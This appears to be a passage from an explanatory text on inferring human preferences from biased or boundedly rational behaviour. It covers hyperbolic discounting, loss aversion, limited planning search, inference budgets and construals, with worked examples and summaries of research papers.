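Suppose she orders her salad by phone before she leaves, so the learner sees both choices. A learner that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 considers two hypotheses, that she values salad at 10 and donuts at 6, or the reverse. Each explains one choice well and the other badly, so the learner stays at even odds, even if she repeats both choices every day for a year. If it had seen only her receipts, it would have concluded that she prefers donuts. A second learner also considers that she may discount hyperbolically with k = 1, and starts with equal odds on all four combinations of values and discounting.

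| Hypothesis | Chance of ordering salad at home | Chance of buying the donut | Chance of both | Posterior after one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad 10, donut 6, no bias | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Salad 6, donut 10, no bias | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Salad 10, donut 6, k = 1 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 70% |
| Salad 6, donut 10, k = 1 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 25% |

The second learner puts the probability that she values the salad more at 72 per cent after one day and over 99 per cent after five such days. This inference doesn't require an exact value of k. Leaving noise aside, her order at home implies that the salad is worth more than (1 + 5k)/(1 + 3k) times as much as the donut, and her purchase implies that it is worth less than 1 + 2k times as much. For k = 1, the limits are 1.5 and 3. The lower limit is above 1 for every positive k, so she must value the salad more, however impatient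 she is.

This still relies on the designer's normative assumption that u is what the woman wants and that the discounting is a mistake. Someone who thought she knew her own mind better in the donut shop than at home would disagree.

There is good evidence that people do not discount the future exponentially. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, reports that people typically want $20 in a month in place of $15 today, which implies a discount rate of about 345 per cent a year, but about $100 if they must wait ten years, which implies about 19 per cent. The hyperbola is also an approximation. Fitted to the one-month answer, it predicts that they would want $615 after ten years. The slides also warn that choices about money are a poor test of impatience, because anyone who can borrow and lend freely should take whichever sum is worth more at market interest rates.

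### People who foresee their own temptation

The discounting formula does not specify how the woman expects to behave later. She is naive if she assumes that she will keep weighing the options as she does now. She is sophisticated if she knows that she will give in at the donut shop. In that case she expects the main road to end in a donut, which is worth 1.5 from home. If a back street reaches the salad bar in five and a half minutes, she takes it, because the salad is then worth 10/6.5 = 1.54. If the back street takes six minutes, the salad is worth 1.43, so she takes the main road and gets the donut.

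People who know they are biased towards the present can still give in to that bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, found that this self-knowledge, which they call sophistication, reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people take pleasures too soon. In their model, when costs are immediate, a small bias can severely harm only naive people, who don't foresee it. When rewards are immediate, it can severely harm only sophisticated people.

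*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a learner that considers both types. It is meant to handle cases like a man who smokes every day but wishes he could quit.

The simulated people are noisily rational apart from the bias, and discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd). When the naive planner imagines a later choice, it keeps counting the delay from the present. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero at each imagined choice, so it correctly predicts what the person will do then. The two programs are otherwise the same. The people may also have false beliefs, for instance about whether a restaurant is open, which they update by Bayes' rule when they see more. The learner jointly infers the person's initial beliefs, rewards, type (naive, sophisticated or without discounting), k and noise level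 by calculating the posterior for every combination on a grid of possible values.

The setting is a small town drawn on a grid, with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now and regretted later. Alice takes the shortest route towards the cafe but turns off into the second donut branch on the way. A preference for the cafe doesn't explain this choice, and a preference for donuts explains it poorly, because the first branch was nearer to where she started. Beth walks to the cafe by a longer route that avoids the second branch.

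The learner concludes that Alice is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past them. Beth may be sophisticated or noisy. If the Noodle Shop is closed, she may also have headed there without knowing it was closed, then settled for the cafe.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same journeys. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker was familiar with the town, and they had seen two earlier journeys suggesting that she liked the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth, ahead of alternatives such as wanting variety. In the second, participants without this background wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth. The researchers sorted these into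 four categories, and the participants' top three matched the model's. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences (perhaps Alice liked the second branch better) above temptation, which explains the journeys only if the rewards fall in a narrow range.

The third experiment used three journeys by one person, two ending at the Donut Store and one at the cafe. The learner gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the cafe, while a model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent chose the cafe. The 7-point margin of error includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the cafe. It is better evidence that they don't just count meals, since most would then have chosen donuts.

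As with the aliens in the maze, the experiments show only that the learner's conclusions match human judgement. Evans and colleagues say that finding a different standard is a priority for further work.

### Losses and small probabilities

A second family of biases concerns risk. In their prospect theory of 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that losses weigh more heavily with people than equal gains, which is called loss aversion, and that people give small probabilities too much weight. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, turn loss aversion into a formula that replaces each reward r with

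f(r) = log(1 + r) for a gain, and −c × log(1 + |r|) for a loss

where c measures how strongly the person avoids losses. Take a coin toss that wins 12 or loses 10. At c = 1 its average value is 0.08, so she accepts it, and at c = 2 it is −1.12, so she refuses.

They distort probabilities by raising each one to a power n and rescaling. With two outcomes, the person acts as if an outcome of probability p had the probability

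w(p) = pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)

Values of n above 1 make likely outcomes seem nearly certain, which Chan and colleagues use to represent the illusion of control. Values below 1 inflate small probabilities, as in prospect theory. At n = 0.5, a 1 per cent chance is treated as about 9 per cent. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount would then pay up to 4.6 for a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning 50, although its expected value is 0.5.

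A woman may refuse a favourable coin toss because of loss aversion, yet buy a lottery ticket that loses money on average because she overweights small chances of winning. A learner that accounts for neither bias would have to infer that she both dislikes and likes gambling. With both biases in its model of her, the learner can explain the two choices by an ordinary liking for money.

Loss aversion is hard to classify as a bias or a value, though. A person with reward r who distorts it by f behaves exactly like a person without bias whose reward is f(r). If losing 10 hurts more than winning 12 pleases, then refusing the coin toss is not a mistake. The learner could not tell from any record of a person's bets whether she is biased or actually values losses and gains this way.

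### What a bias costs a learner that ignores it

To compare many biases at once, Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which defines perfect planning in a task with several steps:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, the person considers every situation s′ that might follow and adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of s′. She averages these sums, weighting each by its probability P, and takes the action with the highest average. A computer solves the equation by starting with rough values and repeatedly updating them with the equation until they stop changing. The model represents each bias as a change to one part of the equation.

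| Part changed | Bias | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Noise | Better actions are exponentially more likely |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each to the power n and rescale |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale |
| Reward | Loss aversion | Replace r with f(r) |
| Sum of rewards | Caring about the best moment, whatever the total | Take the larger of the present reward and a mixture of present and future |
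| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or ignore everything beyond h steps |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Replace r + γV with (r + V)/(1 + kV) |

They simulated the people because no experimenter can assign a bias to a real person or know her true reward function. The first tests used 20 random environments, each with 10 situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They scored the learner by its log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it finally assigns to the true reward function. A learner that never watched anyone would give each of the 64 an equal chance and score 4.16, and one certain of the truth would score 0.

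Treating a biased person as merely noisy hurt the learner's inferences, in some cases so much that it did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. In one small grid example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one lies beyond her planning range. The learner, which assumes she is noisily rational, infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

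The comparison is a little harsh, since this learner assumed β = 10 for everyone. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, so observing them doesn't change the learner's beliefs. A learner that could lower β would therefore probably have stayed closer to its prior, though it would have learned little.

The learner needed only a rough model of the bias to do much better. In many cases it beat the noisy-rationality learner as long as it assumed the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength. It also did better when it mistook one of the two forms of short-sightedness in the table for the other.

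### Why some biases help

Chan and colleagues found that when the learner knew the bias and its strength, every kind of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than it was for a rational person, with strong optimism giving the most accurate results. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose one option is worth some whole number from 1 upwards and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first, so the learner cannot tell from her choices how much it is worth. A noisily rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × value)), which is different for every value. A learner who knows β can therefore work out the value from her exact choice probabilities, but these may take a long time to measure. At β = 1, for example, she picks the worse option about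 7 times in 1,000 if the value is 5, and 2 or 3 times in 1,000 if it is 6.

The donut example works the same way. A rational person who ordered and ate the salad would show that she preferred it, but not by how much. The woman who gives in shows that the salad is worth no more than three times as much as the donut.

In a larger example, a simulated driver had to merge between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four reward functions, which differed in how heavily they weighted speed, so watching them reduced the learner's log loss by only 0.004. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged normally unless speed was weighted very heavily, in which case they went off the road to overtake. Watching them reduced the loss by 0.696.

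Chan and colleagues suggest that it may be worth training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The benefit depends on knowing the bias precisely, and each simulated person in their tests had only one bias. With real people, the learner would have to infer both their biases and their values from the same behaviour.

### Telling a bias from a taste

The woman on her way to the salad bar may simply like salads when she is at home and donuts when she is near a donut shop, rather than being impatient. Watching her repeat the journey would not rule this out, but changing the delay without changing the food would help. If the donut took one minute to fry, its value at the shop would fall to 6/2 = 3, below the salad's 3.33, and an impatient woman would walk on. A woman who simply liked donuts near a donut shop would probably wait.

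This test assumes that the wait affects when she eats the donut but not how much she likes it. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor*, point out that choice data cannot show that a standard model of sequential choice is false without such restrictions. With such restrictions, they could generally narrow the discount factor to a finite set of values in models with an end date.

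Extra assumptions are necessary because the model has more unknowns than a person's behaviour can determine. Rawat and Rust give a formula for the number of unknowns. For someone who faces 10 situations with two actions in each, complete behaviour consists of only 10 independent probabilities, but the model has 211 unknowns: a discount factor, 10 rewards even after fixing one in each situation, and 200 numbers for her beliefs about where each action leads.

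Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The learner can then estimate those probabilities from what actually happens. But this assumption rules out the possibility that Beth is mistaken about the Noodle Shop.

A learner that knows a person's goal can infer the person's biases instead of assuming them in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants only to win the game. This assumption, along with some restrictions on the form that beliefs could take, let them infer what servers believed about their chances when serving in different directions. They attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs.

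Research on mammography shows how difficult it is to identify impatience in real data. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2009) asked why many women do not have mammograms, and reported preliminary evidence of both present bias and naivety about it. Economists often use a simplified version of hyperbolic discounting. In the version given by Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), rewards now and in later periods have weights of 1, bδ, bδ² and so on (they write β for b, but this β is not the rationality parameter). The factor b reduces the weight of every reward that isn't immediate, and δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor.

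In the version they published in 2015, Fang and Wang claimed that exclusion restrictions were generally enough to identify the model. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, found the proof incorrect and incomplete. They also showed that a model could meet the paper's definition of "generically identified" without being identified anywhere. The women in the study may still be biased towards the present, but the proof does not establish that anyone could infer this from their choices.

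A learner that knows the exact discounting formula can still be unable to tell what a person would do without the bias. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses a gym example. Buying a membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits are successive steps with rewards of −1, −16 and 30, and going home has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. A naive person joins but never exercises, while a sophisticated person doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute person, who joins and keeps to the original plan.

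Suppose a second naive woman has the same k. She values having a membership at 1 and exercising at −1, and gets nothing from the benefits of exercise. Like the first naive woman, she values joining at 1 at the start and exercising at −1 once she has joined, so the two behave the same way at any level of noise. But without discounting, the first should exercise, for a total of 13, and the second should buy the membership and stay at home.

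Skalse and Abate prove that this difficulty arises in almost any environment where tasks end. For any true reward function, some other reward function fits the same behaviour but implies different behaviour under another form of discounting, provided the two forms differ in how much they discount the first step. A learner could not tell the two reward functions apart even with unlimited data from that environment.

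The two women would choose differently if the gym made each of them decide when she joined whether she would exercise, with no way to change her mind. At that point, exercise and its benefits are together worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the first woman, so she commits. They are worth −1/2 to the second, so she declines. Choices that people make in advance and cannot reverse are therefore especially useful for separating impatience from taste.

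### Does the list of biases ever end?

People have many more biases than these, and psychologists have probably not found them all. It is also unclear what a complete list would contain. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) observes that AI researchers have no single definition of a rational agent, and that irrationality cannot be defined without one. For example, someone who picks the first acceptable restaurant fails to find the best one, but may be doing as well as anyone could in the time available, so whether this counts as a bias depends on the definition of rationality.

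A designer doesn't need a complete list of biases if the omitted ones have little effect on the task. The results on approximate models are encouraging, and so is the finding that every positive k gives the right ranking of salad and donut. The Bellman equation also has only a few parts, so one formula may roughly cover several biases that psychologists have named separately.

A longer list of biases also gives the learner more ways to explain the same behaviour. Twenty biases, each present or absent, give more than a million possible planners for every reward function, even ignoring how strong each bias is. As the list grows, the learner comes closer to the situation in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, where for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner makes the two consistent.

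Bayes' rule gives some protection, because it gives less weight to explanations that work only for a narrow range of values. At k = 0.1, for example, the donut episode requires the salad to be worth between 1.15 and 1.20 times as much as the donut, so without other evidence the learner will favour a larger k. But this doesn't help with a bias that is missing from the list.

Some errors are also hard to write as a change to the Bellman equation, because every version in the table assumes the person considers all available actions. For example, the woman in the canteen may have taken the cake because she never noticed the salad.

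## Modelling a person who plans less and notices less than the machine

A woman who chose cake without noticing the salad may have no bias towards cake, since she picked the best option she saw. Errors like hers come from limits on how far people think ahead and how much they notice. A designer can build those limits into the learner's model of a person, as a planner that searches ahead for a while, stops, and acts on incomplete information. The model then produces these errors without a separate formula for each one.

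The approach is most useful when a person's plan fails, as in the example where the chess program wrongly inferred that the beginner wanted to lose her queen. Even 18-month-old children offer help to adults whose plans have failed, which suggests that they can tell what the adult was trying to do.

### Searching a little way ahead

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a learner that can do something similar. One of their test problems is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key works only once. In one example, a player who wants the blue gem uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to it, without first collecting two other keys she needs. She gets stuck, and the learner has to work out which gem she wanted.

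The learner's model of the player works as follows.

1. She draws a search budget, the number of positions she will examine before acting. After each one she loses some patience with probability 1 − q, and she stops when this has happened r times. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, she examines about 40 positions on average. About 9 per cent of searches end within 10 positions, and about 4 per cent go past 100.

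2. She examines promising positions first. Each position has a score f, which adds the steps needed to reach it to a rough guess of the distance left to the goal. She picks the next position to examine with probability proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ measures how erratic her search is. At τ = 0.5, she picks a position with a score of 10 over one with a score of 11 about 88 per cent of the time.

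3. When the budget runs out, she walks to the last position she examined and plans again from there. She also plans again if something unexpected happens.

The person's estimate of the remaining distance ignores locked doors, so a route through two of them can look short to her. If she plans far enough ahead, she discovers that she will have no key for the second door, but if she stops planning before that point, she uses her key on the first.

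Suppose the learner initially assigns equal probability to the player wanting the blue gem, which is behind two doors, and wanting a yellow one in the open. A player who wants yellow, or who wants blue and has seen the second door, opens the first door only by accident, 2 per cent of the time. Suppose 40 per cent of players who want blue stop searching before they see the second door, and 90 per cent of these open the first. The chance that a player who wants blue opens the first door is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.37, and seeing the player open it raises the probability that she wants blue from 50 to 95 per cent. A learner that allowed only for accidents would stay at 50 per cent, because it would assign the same 2 per cent chance of opening the door to players who want either gem.

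An exact calculation would have to add up every plan the player might have made, which is practical only in tiny problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It keeps a small set of guesses, or particles, each consisting of one goal and one partial plan. Whenever the player moves, SIPS multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation given that particle's plan. It extends a plan only when the player reaches the end of it or departs from it.

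If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, SIPS copies the heavy ones, drops the light ones and alters some of the copies. It may give a copy a new goal close to the player's current position, which brings back goals it dropped too early, or redo the copy's plan from around the point where it diverged from the player's actual path.

Modelling a person who plans badly therefore takes less computation than modelling one who plans perfectly. Bayesian IRL with noisy rationality must calculate the value of every position for every possible goal before it can interpret a single move, while SIPS only has to plan as far ahead as the player does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of the older method, one of which was unfairly given the player's path in advance so that it could concentrate its calculations there. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal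 first after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picking up a passenger | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
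| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

Scores of 33 per cent with three goals and 5 per cent with twenty are what guessing would give. Bayesian IRL scored this badly because its calculation had not converged, so those rows reflect how much computation it needs more than any flaw in its model of people. The version of Bayesian IRL that was given the path was slightly ahead of SIPS by this stage, although SIPS had been ahead on three of the four tasks after a quarter of the path. SIPS also had an advantage because its own model of the player had generated the imperfect paths. On paths from five real people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gems task and 73 per cent in the blocks task.

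The better evidence for the limited planner is a comparison with human observers. Eight people judged ten paths through the gem maze, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the assisted version of Bayesian IRL. On one path, the player picked up a key, then turned back for a second one that she needed for the blue gem. People switched their guess to the blue gem, as SIPS did. Bayesian IRL still favoured the yellow gem, because it models people as slipping at random, which makes it fairly likely that they will undo their steps.

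### Wrong words and dropped blocks

SIPS treats every mistake as a failure to plan. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two other kinds of mistake. People can lose track of the goal itself, as when someone who means to write "fiery" spells it "firey". They can also have the right goal and a good plan but carry out an action wrongly. At each step in the extended model, the person has a small chance of swapping her goal for a similar one, or correcting an earlier swap, and a small chance of doing something she had not planned.

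In one of their examples, a player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and her tower reads "paer" from top to bottom. Human observers and the extended model both inferred that she meant "pear" as soon as the four letters were in place. A noisy-rationality model rated "reap" as more likely. That inference is sound if one assumes that she knows how to spell, because "reap" is "paer" upside down. Moving the blocks one at a time onto a new tower spells "reap" in four moves, while correcting the word to "pear" takes six.

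The researchers tested the model on 16 gem paths with 18 observers and on 16 block paths with 27. Its correlation with average human judgements was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, higher than for noisy rationality or for versions of the model that left out one kind of mistake. But when the only errors were fumbled actions in the gem maze, models that included only random slips did slightly better. Noisy rationality also did well on bad plans in the block task, where the player had to undo only one or two moves. It is therefore good enough for small mistakes that are quickly corrected, but fails on mistakes that take someone a long way in the wrong direction.

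Alanqary and colleagues also asked observers whether a mistake had occurred. The observers noticed 81 per cent of the mistakes in the gem maze and 70 per cent in the block task, but correctly identified fumbled actions only 20 per cent of the time. Apparently they could infer the goal without knowing what had gone wrong. This matters to a designer who hopes to learn about errors by asking people to point them out.

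### How long the person thinks

In these models the designer chooses how patient a typical person is. It would be better to infer it, since a grandmaster and a beginner may want the same thing and differ only in how far they search. In Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, the hidden variable is how long the person thinks. Each person has their own distribution over budgets b, and the likelihood of an action averages over them:

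P(action | situation) = Σ P(b | person) × P(action | situation, reward, b)

With many planning methods, the learner can compute every term in the sum by running its model of the person's thinking once, instead of once for every budget. These methods improve an answer step by step and can stop at any time, so a search 20 steps deep also produces the answers for depths 1 to 19.

Jacob and colleagues use two mazes to illustrate why a planning budget differs from noise. In the first, a walker can easily find both an orange star and a blue star, and she goes to the orange one. In the second, the best route to the orange star is at least as short but harder to find, and she goes to the blue one. Noisy rationality cannot explain the change, because it makes the probability of an action depend only on the action's true value, which is the same in both mazes. A limited search does explain it, and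 the learner could help her by pointing out the first turning.

They first tested the method on simulated walkers with budgets of 1 to 20 steps, in mazes with five exits. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of moves, against 20 per cent for noisy rationality. Neither percentage is impressive when there are at most four directions to choose from. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, which is a little worrying if the method is mainly meant to find out what people value.

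The second test used nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple". A speaker who thinks one step further notices that another patch is also purple, and calls hers "blue" because it is the bluer of the two. Here the budget counts such steps. According to the inferred budgets, speakers took the extra step only in the hardest rounds, and the weakest pairs never took it. These findings are sensible, but fitting budgets by skill barely improved predictions of which colour the speaker meant. Accuracy was 84.0 per cent, against 83.9 with a noise parameter and 83.3 with a model in which everyone is literal. With budgets fitted by difficulty, it was 82.7, worse than the literal model.

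The third test was chess, where the budget was the number of positions a player explores. Inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The model chose the same move as the human 44.2 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 per cent for an imitator that does no search and 43.6 per cent for a search of fixed length.

The gains in prediction on human data are small, and the inferred budgets are the more interesting result. They are higher where one would expect people to think harder, even though the model's input only sorted players and games into groups, without marking which groups were stronger or slower. The chess test assumed that everyone wants to win, so it shows that a learner can measure how far people think when their goal is given, which is easier than inferring both.

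### Foresight that varies with the situation

The same person may plan several steps ahead in a calm situation and hardly at all when a lorry is approaching. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the depth of planning change from moment to moment. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

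Kim and colleagues extend adversarial IRL, which trains two networks against each other. One learns a reward function by learning to distinguish real people's actions from a simulated person's. The other controls the simulated person and learns to earn that reward. Kim and colleagues train several simulated people who share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. Each uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another network uses the current situation to set how much weight each simulated person gets in predicting what the real person will do.

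| Method | Pedestrians' actions predicted | Drivers' actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

These figures are for episodes not used in training. The middle rows are the useful ones to compare, because they use the same simulated people and differ only in whether the mixture can change during an episode. Letting it change improves the results by 3 or 4 points. It also made the simulated pedestrians more patient. They stood still 15.5 percentage points less often than real people under the standard method, and 4.9 points less often under the new one.

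The method inferred nearly the same values as the standard method. Their reward functions had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, close to the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. Both methods inferred that pedestrians would rather step forward than wait, wherever they were on the road and however close the cars were. The better model of planning mostly improved the explanation of why people waited anyway. Nobody knows the participants' true reward functions, so the methods may agree because both are roughly right or because they share an error.

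The inferred planning depths are also hard to interpret. Near a vehicle, the model shifted weight towards shorter planning for pedestrians and towards longer planning for drivers. Kim and colleagues found that more anxious pedestrians varied their depth less, but the correlation was only −0.30, and it weakened to −0.23 and lost statistical significance once they accounted for task performance. On the highway, the measured shift in depth near other cars did not reproduce well across training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest putting participants under time pressure to check whether the inferred depth falls, which would be a much stronger test than questionnaires.

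### What the person leaves out of the picture

A person can think for a long time and still choose badly because something is missing from her picture of the situation. Psychologists call this simplified picture a construal. In a theory that Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022, value-guided construal, people simplify sensibly, and include a detail only if it improves their plans by more than the effort of keeping it in mind:

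value of a construal = value of acting on it − number of objects in it

The first term is what the person would actually gain by planning as though nothing outside the construal existed. Suppose a driver wants to overtake the car ahead, with another car in the passing lane and a third parked at the roadside. If she considers only the car ahead, she risks a crash, and her plan is worth 40. If she also considers the car in the passing lane, her plan is worth 90, and considering the parked car as well doesn't change that. Subtracting 1 for each car she considers, the three construals are worth 40 − 1 = 39, 90 − 2 = 88 and 90 − 3 = 87, so she does best to ignore the parked car.

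Taken literally, the theory is a little odd, because she would need to know how the parked car could affect her plans before deciding not to think about it. Presumably she judges this largely from experience, which can mislead her. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who learned to drive in southern California and has never had to look out for ice.

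Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) added construals to IRL in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Their learner infers the construal together with the reward function, just as a learner can infer a bias. In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food franchise, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the franchise. A learner that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will infer that she prefers fast food.

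Suppose the learner watches her in three neighbourhoods. In the first, she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building, and she goes to the franchise. Assume that she picks the place she prefers 90 per cent of the time when both seem available to her, and always goes to the franchise when it seems to be the only choice. If the learner starts by treating all its hypotheses as equally likely, it reaches these conclusions.

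| Hypothesis | Chance of the three trips | Posterior if she must know about the doors | Posterior if she may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the doors | 0.009 | 10% | 1% |
| Prefers the franchise, knows about the doors | 0.081 | 90% | 7% |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.9 | not considered | 83% |
| Prefers the franchise, doesn't know | 0.1 | not considered | 9% |

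The first learner assigns a 90 per cent probability to her preferring the franchise, while the second assigns about 83 per cent to her preferring the bakery. Rane and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with three grids, where the doors were light blue notches in dark blue blocks. When the simulated person preferred the harder goal and had not noticed the notches, the learner with construals inferred the preference correctly, while the learner without them was confidently wrong.

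They also give a mathematical limit on the damage. If a learner ignores the person's construal, the value of its resulting policy can differ from that of a learner that knows the construal by at most

γ × R / (1 − γ)² × largest mismatch

where γ is the discount factor and R the largest reward. The mismatch measures how far the person's beliefs about the result of an action are from the truth, and it is 2 if she is certain that an open door is locked. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 180. But with those numbers no policy can be worth more than 10 or less than −10, so the true difference can never exceed 20. The formula is right about what makes the problem worse (large rewards, long horizons, very mistaken beliefs), but it does not show that ignoring construals does serious harm. The simulations do that.

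One hundred people then judged the same paths. In the difficult case, 70 per cent correctly inferred the preference, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in each of the three easier cases. The instructions had warned them that the notches were hard to see and that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. The experiment shows that people can allow for this possibility when someone mentions it, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would think of it themselves.

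### Cones, parked cars and ice

Banerjee and colleagues started from the opposite end. They assumed that the learner knows the reward function and asked whether it can infer what a driver tends to overlook. In their model, the probability of a construal is proportional to

exp(value of the construal + bias)

where the bias adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each object of a given type. A driver with a bias of −10 for ice, for example, leaves an ice patch out unless including it improves her plan by considerably more than 10.

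The test used a small grid. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty, but a car on it slides sideways 40 per cent of the time. A driver who sees everything steers round both ice patches. With a bias of −10, she drives over the first and avoids the second. With a bias of −100, she drives over both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

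They then gave ordinary IRL 100 trips by a driver with the moderate bias. This learner started with the true rewards and penalties, but could add an extra reward for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It assumed that she had seen the ice, so the obvious explanation for her driving over it was that she liked it. Even with these extra rewards, and with her noise level and discount factor free to vary, the learner could not reproduce her driving. The real driver used two icy gaps between cones about equally often. The inferred driver used the first and mostly avoided the second, steered more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

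The failure depends on the learner having few rewards to choose from. With a separate reward for every move in every square, it could have matched how often she made each move, but those rewards would not help predict what she does on another road.

With the right model, the learner could recover some biases much better than others, and it was least accurate where inattention mattered most. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and observed each on 125 trips. The estimates were good for ice and cones but poorer for parked cars, because overlooking a parked car can be disastrous. If noticing one improves a driver's plan by 100 points, she will notice it practically every time whether her bias is −20 or −50, so her behaviour doesn't show which it is.

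They also tried the method on ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. A neural network drove one of the cars and could see only one other vehicle, chosen according to the network's biases. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate those biases. The other cars followed the paths of real ones, but the driver was simulated, so the method has not yet been shown to work on human inattention. It also assumes that a driver decides at the start of a trip what to notice and never revises that choice.

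### When the person divides up the world differently

A missing object is the simplest case, because the learner only has to delete something from its own picture to get the person's. But sometimes the person has different concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, recall the finding that young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. If a child always takes the tall glass of juice, a learner that thinks in terms of volume will infer that he likes tall glasses, when he actually wants more juice. The learner can't get the child's picture by deleting something from its own, because the child is judging quantity by height.

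In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a learner would pick up human values more easily if it grouped things as people do. People judged short descriptions of actions on ten aspects of value, including ethics, honesty and fairness. People and several language models also judged how similar the actions were to one another. A learner then chose actions and received rewards that reflected the human value judgements of those actions.

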